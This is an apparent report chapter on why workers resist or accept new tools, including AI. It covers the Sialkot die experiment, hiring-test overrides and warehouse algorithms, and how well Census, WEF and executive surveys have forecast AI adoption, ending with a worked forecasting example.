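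Markus (1980), in *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, argued that power explained resistance best. One of her two cases was an accounting system at a large chemical and energy company. Before the system was introduced, accountants in each division kept their own records and sent summaries to head office, so they could explain anything unusual before others saw it. The new system put every transaction into a database that head office controlled and could inspect at any time. Head office accountants were delighted, but one division kept its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, until someone took them away.

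The system broke down often, produced late reports and made data entry clumsy, but engineers had fixed most of these faults by March 1978. About a year later, the divisional accountants had grudgingly accepted it for balance sheets and taxes but still resisted using it to analyse the profits on each product. Bad engineering can't easily explain resistance that outlasted the repairs, and personality doesn't explain why accountants in one office welcomed the system while those in another fought it. But the divisions already had a product report that worked, and the new system would have required them to enter transactions under about a thousand product codes. Some of the remaining resistance was therefore probably a sensible judgement about the system's usefulness.

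In the other case, a manufacturer introduced a production planning system at two plants. One plant cast metal parts, scrapped about 40% of them and often delivered late to the other plant, which finished them. The system would have exposed these delays. The casting plant had much more experience with computers, yet it kept its own system and entered data into the new one only to satisfy headquarters. The finishing plant, which had little computing experience, changed over at once. If inexperience or fear of computers had caused the resistance, the finishing plant should have been the one to resist.

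Markus reconstructed both cases afterwards and called her evidence suggestive. A randomised experiment in Pakistan later tested the related idea that people resist a useful technology when its benefits go to someone else.

### The football cutters of Sialkot

The city of Sialkot makes about 30 million footballs a year. Most have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which a cutter stamps out of artificial leather with a metal die under a hydraulic press. Pentagons don't fit together without gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24% of each sheet they cut into pentagons. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues designed a die that packed the pentagons more tightly, so that a sheet produced about 272 instead of 250 (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2016). The new die reduced a firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The median firm would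 have saved $413 a month and recovered the cost of switching in 43 days.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die, with a half-hour demonstration, to 35 firms chosen at random. They expected rapid adoption. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made at least 1,000 balls with it. One of the 97 firms that were not given the die had also made that many.

More than 90% of the firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the die slowed the cutters down. In later timed tests, cutters using the die took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds a sheet, about 27% longer than usual. Unless the owner raised the piece rate, the firm kept the savings on leather and the cutter earned less. Cutting labour made up less than 1% of the cost of a ball, so owners could easily have compensated the cutters, but few did. The one adopter that had not received a free die was among the largest firms in the city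 and paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus. It bought 32 of the dies in those 15 months.

In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business into two groups. They reminded all 31 about the die and offered another demonstration. In 15 firms they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, to show the owner that they could use the die well. Printers had a similar but weaker reason to resist, because the new layout required a change to the printing process.

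| | Payment offered | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Had not yet adopted the die | 13 | 13 |
| Of those, adopted within six months | 5 | 0 |

These numbers are small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers checked all 25.9 million ways they could have divided the firms, and none would have given a larger effect over the first six months. One firm in the reminder group adopted the die in the following six months.

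The experiment changed more than the reward, because owners in the payment group also heard the explanation about incentives and received leather for practice and $50 towards overheads. Atkin and colleagues argue that the money did not simply cover the cost of switching, since the whole package was worth $320, less than the median firm would have saved in a month. An owner who knew the true savings would hardly have needed it. The design can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the explanation, so either may have contributed.

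An earlier innovation in the same city supports the incentive account. In 1994 firms began to use a die that cut two pentagons at a time instead of one, which made cutters faster and raised their piece-rate earnings. All 14 owners who remembered how quickly they adopted it had done so within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. A general dislike of new tools can't explain why cutters accepted this die and resisted the other.

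### Why surveys would have pointed to the wrong remedy

Before the payment experiment, Atkin and colleagues had asked owners to rank their reasons for not using the free die. Ten of the 18 who answered put their cutters' unwillingness first. These owners were right about who was resisting, but their answer didn't explain why. An owner might reasonably have responded with more training, a stern talk or a new cutter, none of which would have changed the piece rate.

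A questionnaire about the die's usefulness would have done worse. One owner told the research team that the die produced only 2 to 4 extra panels a sheet. While the owner was out of the room, his cutter got 279 panels from a sheet and told the team he could get 10 to 12 extra. When the owner came in and asked him the same question, the cutter replied, "only 2 to 4 extra panels." The owner then asked to watch him cut a sheet, and the cutter got 275. The firm later adopted the die.

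If a survey had asked how useful the die was, the owner would sincerely have rated it low, and the cutter would probably have done the same to protect his pay. Anyone comparing the two answers would have taken their agreement as confirmation that the die was not useful. The payment was conditional on demonstrating the die to the owner, and the demonstration exposed the error.

Asking what would help might not have revealed the remedy either. When the researchers later asked owners why they had not tied pay to the new die, the most common answer, given by 6 of 18, was that workers would expect more incentives in future. Most cutters thought it was not their place to suggest changes to their pay. Almost no owner or cutter reported ever discussing the subject.

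### When an override is a correction

Cutters avoided a tool that would have helped the firm, but workers also reject advice that would have harmed it. The barcode studies in American hospitals found that nurses overrode a system because labels were torn or wet. To tell whether workers are resisting a system or correcting its mistakes, an employer needs to compare what happened after overrides with what would have happened without them.

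*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) came close to doing this with a hiring test that 15 firms introduced for low-skilled service jobs. An online questionnaire rated applicants green, yellow or red, and human resources managers could hire anyone they wanted. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, which let the researchers compare workers hired with and without it. The test increased the time that new workers stayed in the job by about a quarter. Longer stays matter to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

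Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one and rejected the higher-rated one. They divided the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants. For example, a manager who has three green and two yellow applicants and hires one of each colour makes two exceptions, because the yellow applicant was chosen over two greens. If the manager had hired both yellows, each would have been chosen over three greens, making six exceptions, so the exception rate is 33%. The average across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

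Workers stayed about 6% less time, roughly six days for the median worker, when their manager's rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher. Managers with better information than the test should have made better hires when they overruled it. Some applicants rated green or yellow, whom managers had passed over for reds, got a job at the same place in a later month, and they stayed 12 to 14% longer than those reds. Managers who overruled the test more often did not hire people who produced more per hour, so they didn't seem to be giving up longer stays for higher productivity.

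The main weakness is that the data recorded hires but not job offers. If a green applicant turned down the job, the manager's next choice would look like an exception. Refused offers are less likely to explain the pattern, though, because it persisted where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. The result is also an average, and some individual exceptions were surely right. It concerns simple jobs and managers who had few chances to learn from their mistakes because they didn't supervise the people they hired.

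At the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to put the items in. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall. In some cases, which the researchers call "information deviations", the packer knew something the algorithm didn't and found a better solution. In others, called "complexity deviations", the packer avoided an instruction that was awkward to carry out.

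The researchers changed the packing instructions by building a new algorithm that allowed for the ways in which workers were likely to deviate, then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that the share of targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. A manager who treated every deviation as disobedience would have missed this improvement and stopped packers from using their better solutions.

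Evidence from shops is also divided. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers postponed orders when the system recommended ordering and rushed to order when it didn't, which the researchers attribute to bias. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that managers at a large retailer improved on a forecasting model when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, but made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people or their incentives conflicted with accuracy. An employer could therefore let managers override forecasts for new products, but ask for a written reason when it has years of sales data.

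Amazon has chosen stricter enforcement for a recent AI system that recommends how to allocate warehouse staff. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers repeatedly overriding the system, often because they feared it would leave their area short of people. Some complained that it lacked information. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, the system recommended staffing cuts after brief slowdowns, and one manager asked whether it took into account which workers were physically suited to a task. In a planning document, Amazon called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". Enforcement would be the right response if managers were protecting their own areas at the warehouse's expense, but if the system lacks information that managers have, enforcement will make its errors do more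 harm. Neither article gives outcomes for overridden and accepted recommendations, so it isn't clear which is true.

Where errors do little harm, a randomised test could show whether people are right to override a system. Suppose managers want to override 200 staffing recommendations. The employer lets them do so in 100 cases chosen at random and applies the system's recommendation in the rest. If late parcels rise in 30 of the cases the managers decided and in 15 of the others, most of the overrides were probably mistakes. If the numbers are reversed, the managers were correcting the system. A hospital could not ethically test drug alerts this way, but independent pharmacists could judge a sample of overrides without knowing what the nurse had decided.

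### Algorithm aversion

Some people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a pattern they called "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, participants who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, and therefore make some mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who made similar errors.

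Later experiments found limits to this aversion. Dietvorst and his colleagues reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, though experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. A preference for human judgement is therefore a poor default explanation for low use. This explanation is most plausible where workers have recently seen the system fail or are experts in the task.

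Kohei Kawaguchi's 2021 field experiment tested a related remedy at a vending-machine company. An algorithm advised staff on which drinks to stock, and they were more likely to follow it when it took their sales forecasts into account. Giving workers some influence over the advice may reduce their aversion to it, and may also add information the algorithm lacks. Higher compliance alone can't show which happened, so a company copying the idea should measure sales too.

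Apparent aversion to AI can also reflect concern for reputation. When the AI disagreed with the freelancers in Almog's study, they rejected its answer eight percentage points more often if an evaluator could see their AI use. When their use was hidden, they still rejected its answer in 36% of disagreements, probably from a mix of overconfidence, distrust of the AI and well-founded doubts.

### Why workers with access don't use AI

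Surveys of AI users and non-users can suggest causes to test. The shares for the four main reasons that non-users gave Gallup in 2026 for not using AI add up to 171%, so the average non-user gave at least 1.7 reasons. Removing one obstacle therefore probably won't lead everyone who named it to start using the tool.

The reasons also differ in how clearly they identify a cause. Worries about compliance may disappear if an employer states which data staff may enter. "I prefer to keep working as I do" could mean habit, lack of training, a poor tool, or an expectation that any time saved will bring more work. As in Sialkot, people who expect a technology to reduce their pay may give a more acceptable reason for resisting it.

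Managers may influence several of these causes at once. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel that surveyed more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after allowing for demographic differences. Employees who received useful feedback from managers were more likely to see a clear strategy. Makridis suggests that people infer the strategy more from everyday conversations with their managers than from formal announcements.

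A company should not expect to gain the 27 points by writing a strategy, because frequent users are more likely to have heard about their company's strategy, and companies with a clear plan have probably also bought better tools and training. Frequent AI use also rose with seniority, from a little over 20% of staff without management duties to over 40% of senior leaders. Leaders may have more suitable tasks, more freedom to experiment or earlier access, and each of these would call for a different response.

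Fear of losing one's job is a less reliable sign that someone does not use AI than it seems. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis) reports that frequent users were more than twice as likely to fear that their job would disappear within five years as people who used AI a few times a month or year. Frequent use may make people more aware of what AI can do, or people in exposed jobs may have more reason both to use it and to worry. Among employees who felt respected or thought their organisation cared about them, frequent use was associated with a much smaller increase in fear. Gallup sells management advice, but the study followed the same workers over time, which rules out some differences between people as explanations.

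The content of a job may matter more than fear in whether people use AI. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees, nearly all of them analysts, consultants, managers or directors. People whose jobs required a wider range of skills and gave them more autonomy were more likely to use AI. Feelings of threat were less consistently related to use, and people who thought AI was adding to their tasks and responsibilities used it more often. AI use was self-reported, and because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't show whether varied work leads to AI use or whether AI users take on more varied work.

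An experiment within a survey is better evidence on reward, though only about attitudes. In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries in January of that year. All read the same description of an imaginary technology called Alpha. A random third were told only that their employer would give it to them. Another third were also told that they could give input on how best to use it, and the remaining third that they would earn a bonus if it made them more productive.

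The prospect of a bonus improved workers' views of the technology, but one of the questions was about the technology's effect on pay, which a bonus would improve almost by definition. The prospect of giving input had no significant effect. Consulting workers may still be worthwhile, because one sentence about input in a survey is a weak substitute for real influence, and workers may have learned from experience to distrust such promises. Nobody in the experiment used Alpha, so the results don't show how much better views would increase actual use. Amazon sponsored the survey, although the researchers say they designed it and carried out the research independently.

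### Six checks, in order

The most practical way to find out why people aren't using a tool is to check for obstacles in a fixed order: access, permission, usefulness, skill, reward and then attitude. Access and permission come first because they are easy to check and because the answers to later questions mean little without them. Someone who has never been able to log in, for example, can't say much about whether the tool is useful. Attitude comes last because frustration with any of the other five can look like a bad attitude.

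| Possible cause | Quick check | Trial that changes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Watch people log in on their own equipment | Give working licences to a random half of the waiting list |
| Permission | Ask whether a named task with named data is allowed, and compare the answers with the policy | Send a random half of teams a signed list of permitted uses |
| Usefulness | Time the same kind of task with and without the tool, and judge the quality | Fix the most common fault for a random half of teams |
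| Skill | Ask people to complete one of their own tasks with the tool | Give a random half an hour's coaching on their own work |
| Reward | Work out who gains or loses pay, time and credit when someone uses it | Let a random half keep some of the time they save |
| Attitude | Ask for objections in private, once the other obstacles have gone | Arrange discussions with respected colleagues who use it, for a random half |

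In each trial, the other half carries on as before, and both halves otherwise get the same treatment. The measure of success should be useful work done with the tool, not the number of prompts. The reward trial needs particular care, because a bonus for the number of prompts would probably lead staff to submit repeats, as the query quota did at the Chinese medical-device firm. The Sialkot researchers instead paid cutters to show the owner what the die could do, which revealed its value.

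A trial that changes one thing can miss a cause if another obstacle remains. Suppose that 10% of staff use a tool when they have neither training nor clear permission, 12% with only training, 13% with only permission, and 35% with both. Separate trials of training and permission would find gains of two and three percentage points, and the company might abandon both. If there are enough staff, it is better to compare four groups that receive neither change, training only, permission only, or both. Otherwise, the company should fix each obstacle it finds for everybody before testing the next. The researchers in Sialkot followed roughly this order. They provided free dies and a demonstration, which dealt with access and much of the skill problem, before they tested payment.

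These trials require more people than many companies expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 20% to 35%, a trial needs about 135 people in each group. Colleagues share managers and tips, so assigning whole teams is usually safer. If teams have ten people and the correlation between teammates' use is .1, the trial needs roughly twice as many people, or about 26 teams in each group. A smaller company can introduce a change to a few teams each month in random order and compare those who have it with those still waiting. However, it can detect only large effects this way.

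People who still don't use the tool after all these changes are the most likely to be truly unwilling, but some may face an obstacle that nobody thought to check. Information alone may not persuade them, since it didn't detectably increase use in the Danish ChatGPT experiment. An employer can respect a principled objection, for instance by giving the person other tasks, without treating it as a fault in the rollout.

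Apparently firm attitudes can change when employers act on complaints. *Resistance to change* studied the introduction of an office computer system over three years and found that resistance drew attention to faults in the hardware, the software and the organisation. Users moved from general scepticism to critical acceptance, and the organisation gave more weight to ease of use in its decisions about the system. This was a single case without a comparison group, so the users might have accepted the system anyway. But a survey in the first months would have recorded their scepticism as opposition to computers, although some of it was about faults that needed fixing.

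## How survey forecasts of AI adoption have turned out

Employers control much of what workers need to use a new tool, such as licences, permission and training, so their plans should be a useful guide to adoption. Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they think they will be using it during the next six months. Researchers can compare these forecasts with the use that firms report six months later.

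According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the Bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses each year and sends the survey to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each firm receives it about every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms, or one in ten, replied each time. Firms that reply may differ from those that don't, but this problem affects both questions.

### Six months ahead

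*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. Use at first grew more slowly than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at close to the expected rate. The first and last rows of the table show Highfill and Samuels's figures as reported by TechInformed, and the middle row shows Allen's.

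| When firms answered | What they expected within six months | What firms later reported |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Share using AI to rise by over a quarter | It rose by 14% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% using AI | In line with that by the end of June |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% using AI | Just over 21% |

The 2023 forecast was close on the share of firms using AI but not on its growth. If 4% of firms were using AI at the time, firms expected the share to reach about 5%, and it reached about 4.6%, a miss of less than half a percentage point. But the growth they expected was almost twice what occurred, and a forecaster who assumed no change would have done nearly as well. The survey had become more useful by late 2025, when about 18% of firms were using AI. Firms' expectations then missed by about one point, while an assumption of no change would have missed by around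 three.

The two questions also cover different periods. A firm that uses AI once in March can truthfully say it will use AI in the next six months, but will answer no to a question about the last two weeks of June. This should make expectations look slightly too high and may explain part of the early overestimate.

Perhaps the best evidence that asking firms about their plans helps to forecast AI use is that their answers changed before use did. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, checked the same data separately and found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Use began to rise faster at the start of 2025, which a forecast made in autumn 2024 by extending the trend would have missed.

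Highfill and Samuels think the narrowing gap is consistent with firms learning to judge what they can use AI for, but they want a longer series to confirm it. Newer figures give some reason for doubt. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. By the two weeks ending 4 October, 24.6% were using it, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Even the highest forecast was 1.6 points too low, and the latest forecast's six-month period still had a month left. Firms may have learned to forecast steady growth before growth sped up again.

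### Differences between industries

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' paper summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports an average forecast error within two percentage points, but accuracy that varied greatly across industries. An error of two points is small in professional services, where about a third of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but it would have been large for the whole economy at the start of 2024, when 4.6% of firms did.

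At the end of 2025, firms in professional services and finance, which use AI more than most industries, underestimated how much their use would grow. Goldschlag reports that firms in both industries expected a rise of about three points over six months, which would have taken them from the 33% and 30% that Allen gives to about 36% and 33%. By mid-2026 the shares were 37.6% and 36.0%, according to CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*. Neither miss is conclusive, because the standard error for a single industry is one to three points. A planner forecasting one industry should average several rounds of the survey and still expect a wider margin of error than for the country.

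### When the question changed

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question about firms' use of AI. It had previously asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", so an insurer that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have said no. The new question asks about "any of its business functions", so the same insurer should now say yes. Reported use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November.

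Very little of that jump was real growth. Use had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month, and two months at that rate account for roughly 0.7 of the 7.3 points. The exact figure can't be known because the last answers under the old wording and the first under the new are weeks apart. A government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

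Multiplying all the old figures by 1.73 would not repair the series, because the effect of the new wording differed too much between industries. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. This makes sense, since a consultancy's product is its paperwork, whereas a factory may use AI in its accounts department but not on the production line. The national multiplier would raise manufacturing's old figure from about 4.7% to 8%, but firms reported about 12% under the new wording. It would raise the figure for professional services from 23% to 39%, but firms reported 33%.

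Three rules are enough for most purposes:

- Compare an expectation only with an outcome that the Bureau measured under the same wording. Expectations from April to September 2025 fell due after the old question had gone, so nobody can score them.
- Calculate growth separately on each side of the break. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the data with a gap and no attempt to bridge it. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use was about 12% in September 2025, 30% in February 2026 and 40% in October 2026. Someone who joined up the figures would conclude that use had more than tripled in 13 months. Under the new wording alone, it rose by a third in eight.
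- If a single series is unavoidable, adjust each industry by its own ratio, and mark the earlier years as estimates.

A survey organisation can avoid most of this trouble by asking a random half of respondents the old question and the other half the new one for a round or two. The difference between the two halves' answers is then the effect of the wording.

The break also means that the good result for late 2025 rests on little evidence. When Highfill and Samuels published their paper, only one quarter's expectations under the new wording had reached their target date.

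The Bureau changed the survey again on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order on the term, it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, and gives a different list of examples. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms now don't know whether they use it, and that nobody has established a link to the new name. The share was 10% to 11% in late 2025. These answers can distort the results as much as the forecasting error. If a fifth of the firms that don't know are using AI, true use is two to three points higher than the reported figure. Forecasts that firms made in the six months before the change will also be compared with answers to the new question.

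### What the Census comparison leaves out

This survey counts firms, and about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, though they employ only 27% of workers. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. The share of workers who use AI themselves is different again, at 41% for generative AI at work in a separate survey of individuals that Allen also examined. Bonney and colleagues note that workers can use AI in a firm that hasn't adopted it, and a firm can adopt it without its workers doing so. So even a firm that correctly predicts its own adoption has not predicted whether its staff will cooperate.

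Firms' errors, like workers', can cancel out in the totals. Errors that cancel out don't matter for a national forecast, but they could badly mislead a supplier that wants to know which customers will buy.

Highfill and Samuels compared totals, but the Bureau could measure these errors firm by firm. Each firm's third questionnaire arrives about 24 weeks after its first, so the Bureau could compare the firm's expectation with its later answer and calculate separate conversion rates for firms that said yes and firms that said no.

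The share of firms using AI also doesn't show how much each firm uses it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that most firms do not use AI very intensively or at all. A company could meet its own forecast of using AI by giving one department a chatbot, even if the other departments resisted AI for years.

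The "actual" adoption figure is also a survey answer. The respondent may not know about AI tools that staff use without approval, or may report a tool that staff have abandoned. The comparison therefore shows that firms' expectations agree with their later reports, which is easier to achieve than agreement with usage records.

### Whether AI did what firms wanted it for

Highfill and Samuels also compared firms' reasons for adopting AI with what happened later in their industries. The reasons came from a 2019 Census survey of firms that had used AI between 2016 and 2018. Firms most often wanted to improve the quality or reliability of their processes, upgrade outdated ones, automate tasks that people did, or expand their range of goods and services.

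Only the last of these showed up fairly clearly in the data. Productivity later grew faster in industries where more firms wanted to expand their range. Industries where more firms wanted to automate labour used more capital and bought in fewer services, but labour's contribution to their growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount compared with other industries.

This is weak evidence that automation failed, because few firms used AI in those years and industry totals are too coarse to show the effect of those that did. But it is a good reason not to treat an announced intention to replace labour as a forecast of job losses. Firms have predicted fairly well whether they will use AI, but their record of predicting what it will do for them is poor or unknown.

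### The share of work done by machines

The World Economic Forum has published longer-term forecasts in its Future of Jobs reports. It asks large employers around the world what share of work tasks machines do now and what share they expect machines to do in a few years.

| Edition | Share done by machines at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
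| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% mainly by technology, 30% by people and technology together | About a third each by 2030 |

In 2020, employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected the share of work tasks done by machines to rise by 14 points in five years. Three years later it had risen by one point. The 2018 survey's forecast was also about eight points too high. In 2023, employers forecast a lower share than they had in 2020, for a date two years later.

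Whether the 2020 forecast came true depends on how the 2025 figures are counted, because the Forum had changed its categories by then. If only work done mainly by technology counts, machines did 22% of tasks, less than half the forecast share. Counting all the work shared between people and technology raises that to 52%, more than forecast, and counting half of it gives 37%.

No employer measures the share of tasks that machines do, so an executive who answers 33% is guessing about the present as well as the future. The Forum also surveyed different employers each time, so the rise from 33% to 34% may be noise. The two forecasts that have come due with their categories unchanged, for 2022 and for the first three years after 2020, both predicted too much automation.

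### Forecasts by executives

Executives are much better at forecasting quantities they track every month. The CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, covers chief financial officers and other finance executives every quarter. In the *Internet Appendix* (2026) to their study of AI, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues compared the panel's year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices, unit costs and wages with what the same firms later reported. The forecasts were close to the results when averaged by industry, across 14 industries in each year from 2022 to 2025. The panel's sales forecasts also followed the national figures well in those years, but missed the strong recovery of 2021.

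The researchers argue that this record makes the executives' expectations about AI more credible. That is only partly persuasive, because none of the four quantities concerns AI. A finance chief has years of wage data to learn from, but at most three years of experience with generative AI. The averages also hide the errors of individual firms, as the Census totals do.

Early evidence suggests that executives judge AI less accurately than they judge wages. The main study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), reports that executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their own answers about revenue and jobs implied. For 2025, the perceived gain averaged 1.8% and the implied gain 0.6%. The paper attributes the gap to revenue that has yet to arrive, but optimism would also produce it.

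The panel also made a forecast for 2026 that can be checked in early 2027. Of the firms surveyed, 58.5% had invested in AI in 2025, and 85.4% expected to in 2026. Part of the rise comes from a difference in the questions. For 2025, executives had to say they had invested, whereas for 2026 any planned spending above zero counted, even a single subscription. A check of the forecast should use the spending measure for both years.

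### Jobs, as executives and employees see them

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees who answered the same question expected AI to raise it by 0.5%.

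The 0.7% is an average for four countries, but the researchers surveyed employees only in the United States. American executives expected a cut of 1.2%, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), so the gap is wider when both groups are American. In a firm of 10,000 people, the executives' forecast amounts to 120 fewer jobs and the employees' forecast to 50 more.

Executives should know more than employees about future staffing because they decide how many people to employ. But more than 90% of them reported that AI had made no difference to employment at their firm over the previous three years, so their forecast isn't based on changes they have already seen. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel some pressure to present AI as a way to become more efficient, which would push their answers towards cuts. Employees have a reason to err the other way, since few people like to predict their own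 redundancy. Both forecasts run to about the end of 2028, and neither group has a track record on this question.

The disagreement matters for estimating resistance even before it is clear who is right. Employees who expect AI to add jobs may tell a survey that they are relaxed about it. If the executives carry out their plans, those employees will have based their answers on an expectation that proved wrong.

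### What has forecast well, and for how long

Survey forecasts have been most accurate when firms predicted their own actions or finances six to twelve months ahead, in terms they could check, and when the answers of many firms were averaged. The Census question and the CFO panel's sales and wage forecasts meet all these conditions. The Danish workers' plans for using ChatGPT over just two weeks were also close to the use they reported.

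The Forum's forecasts looked four or five years ahead and concerned a quantity that nobody measures. We can't tell from the record which of these problems contributed more to their failure. A five-year forecast of something countable, such as the number of licences a firm pays for, might be more accurate, but nobody seems to have kept one for AI.

The errors also go in both directions, so they don't support a standard discount. The Forum's employers expected too much automation, while American firms expected too much AI use in 2023 and too little in 2026. Anyone adjusting a six-month expectation should widen the range both upward and downward, and should be most careful when use has just started to speed up or slow down. The CFO panel missed the recovery of 2021 despite decades of practice.

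## Building a deployment forecast from attitude data

An employer can forecast the use of a tool more accurately than a national survey can, because it can first try the tool with some of its own staff and compare what each person said with what they did. This gives a conversion rate for each survey answer, meaning the share of people who gave that answer and went on to use the tool. The employer can then apply these rates to survey percentages to forecast use.

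### Seven steps

1. Define the outcome and the date. "Adoption" could mean one login or a changed job. A usable definition is "the share of all staff who use the tool for a work task at least once a week during the fourth month after launch".
2. Start from the adoption record of comparable tools. The company's own logs from its last similar rollout are best, and national rates for the same occupations come next.
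3. Estimate access. Count the people who will have a working licence, permission and some training by that date.
4. Apply conversion rates from a pilot. Ask everyone beforehand whether they will use the tool weekly. Once the novelty has faded, use the log to find what share of those who said yes became weekly users, and what share of those who said no.
5. Discount token use. Reading a sample of sessions, with consent, gives a rough idea of how many logged users are only pretending.
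6. State a range, and list what could push the result outside it.
7. Revise on logged use. Decide before launch when to check the log and what result would change the forecast.

### The record of comparable tools

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed national data on how American workers use generative AI. It draws on four waves of an online survey of American adults between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 13,900 employed respondents in total. The survey showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job.

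| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85% |
| Personal financial advisers | 80% |
| Software developers | 79% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 15% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |

Rates of AI use were much lower for single tasks than for whole occupations. The highest task rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3% of tasks had a rate above 50%. The rate for software developers was 79% because most of them use AI for at least one part of the job. A forecast that 80% of staff will use a tool built for one task therefore needs unusually strong justification.

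These rates count any use of any product, so they need adjusting before they can serve as a starting point for weekly use. In *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, Chalfant (2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of American employees used AI at least weekly. Comparing that with the 45% suggests that around two-thirds of users use AI weekly, though the two surveys used different questions. Some occupations in the record also have as few as 20 respondents, which gives a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points.

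Planners sometimes start instead from an exposure score, a prediction of how much AI could help with a job. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers tended to use AI less than their jobs' high scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills.

Rates calculated from chatbot logs are no more reliable. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task officially assigned to occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. The software that classifies the conversations usually has no information about the user's job, so it puts a lawyer editing a contract and a scientist editing an article in the same category.

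### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company with 1,000 staff wants to know how many will use an AI drafting assistant weekly in the fourth month after launch. Everyone answers a survey, and 62% say they will. The company then runs a pilot with 100 people in the same proportions, 62 who said yes and 38 who said no. By the end, 43 of those who said yes (about 70%) and 8 of those who said no (about 20%) are weekly users.

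Forecast = 0.62 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.20 = 0.434 + 0.076 = 51%

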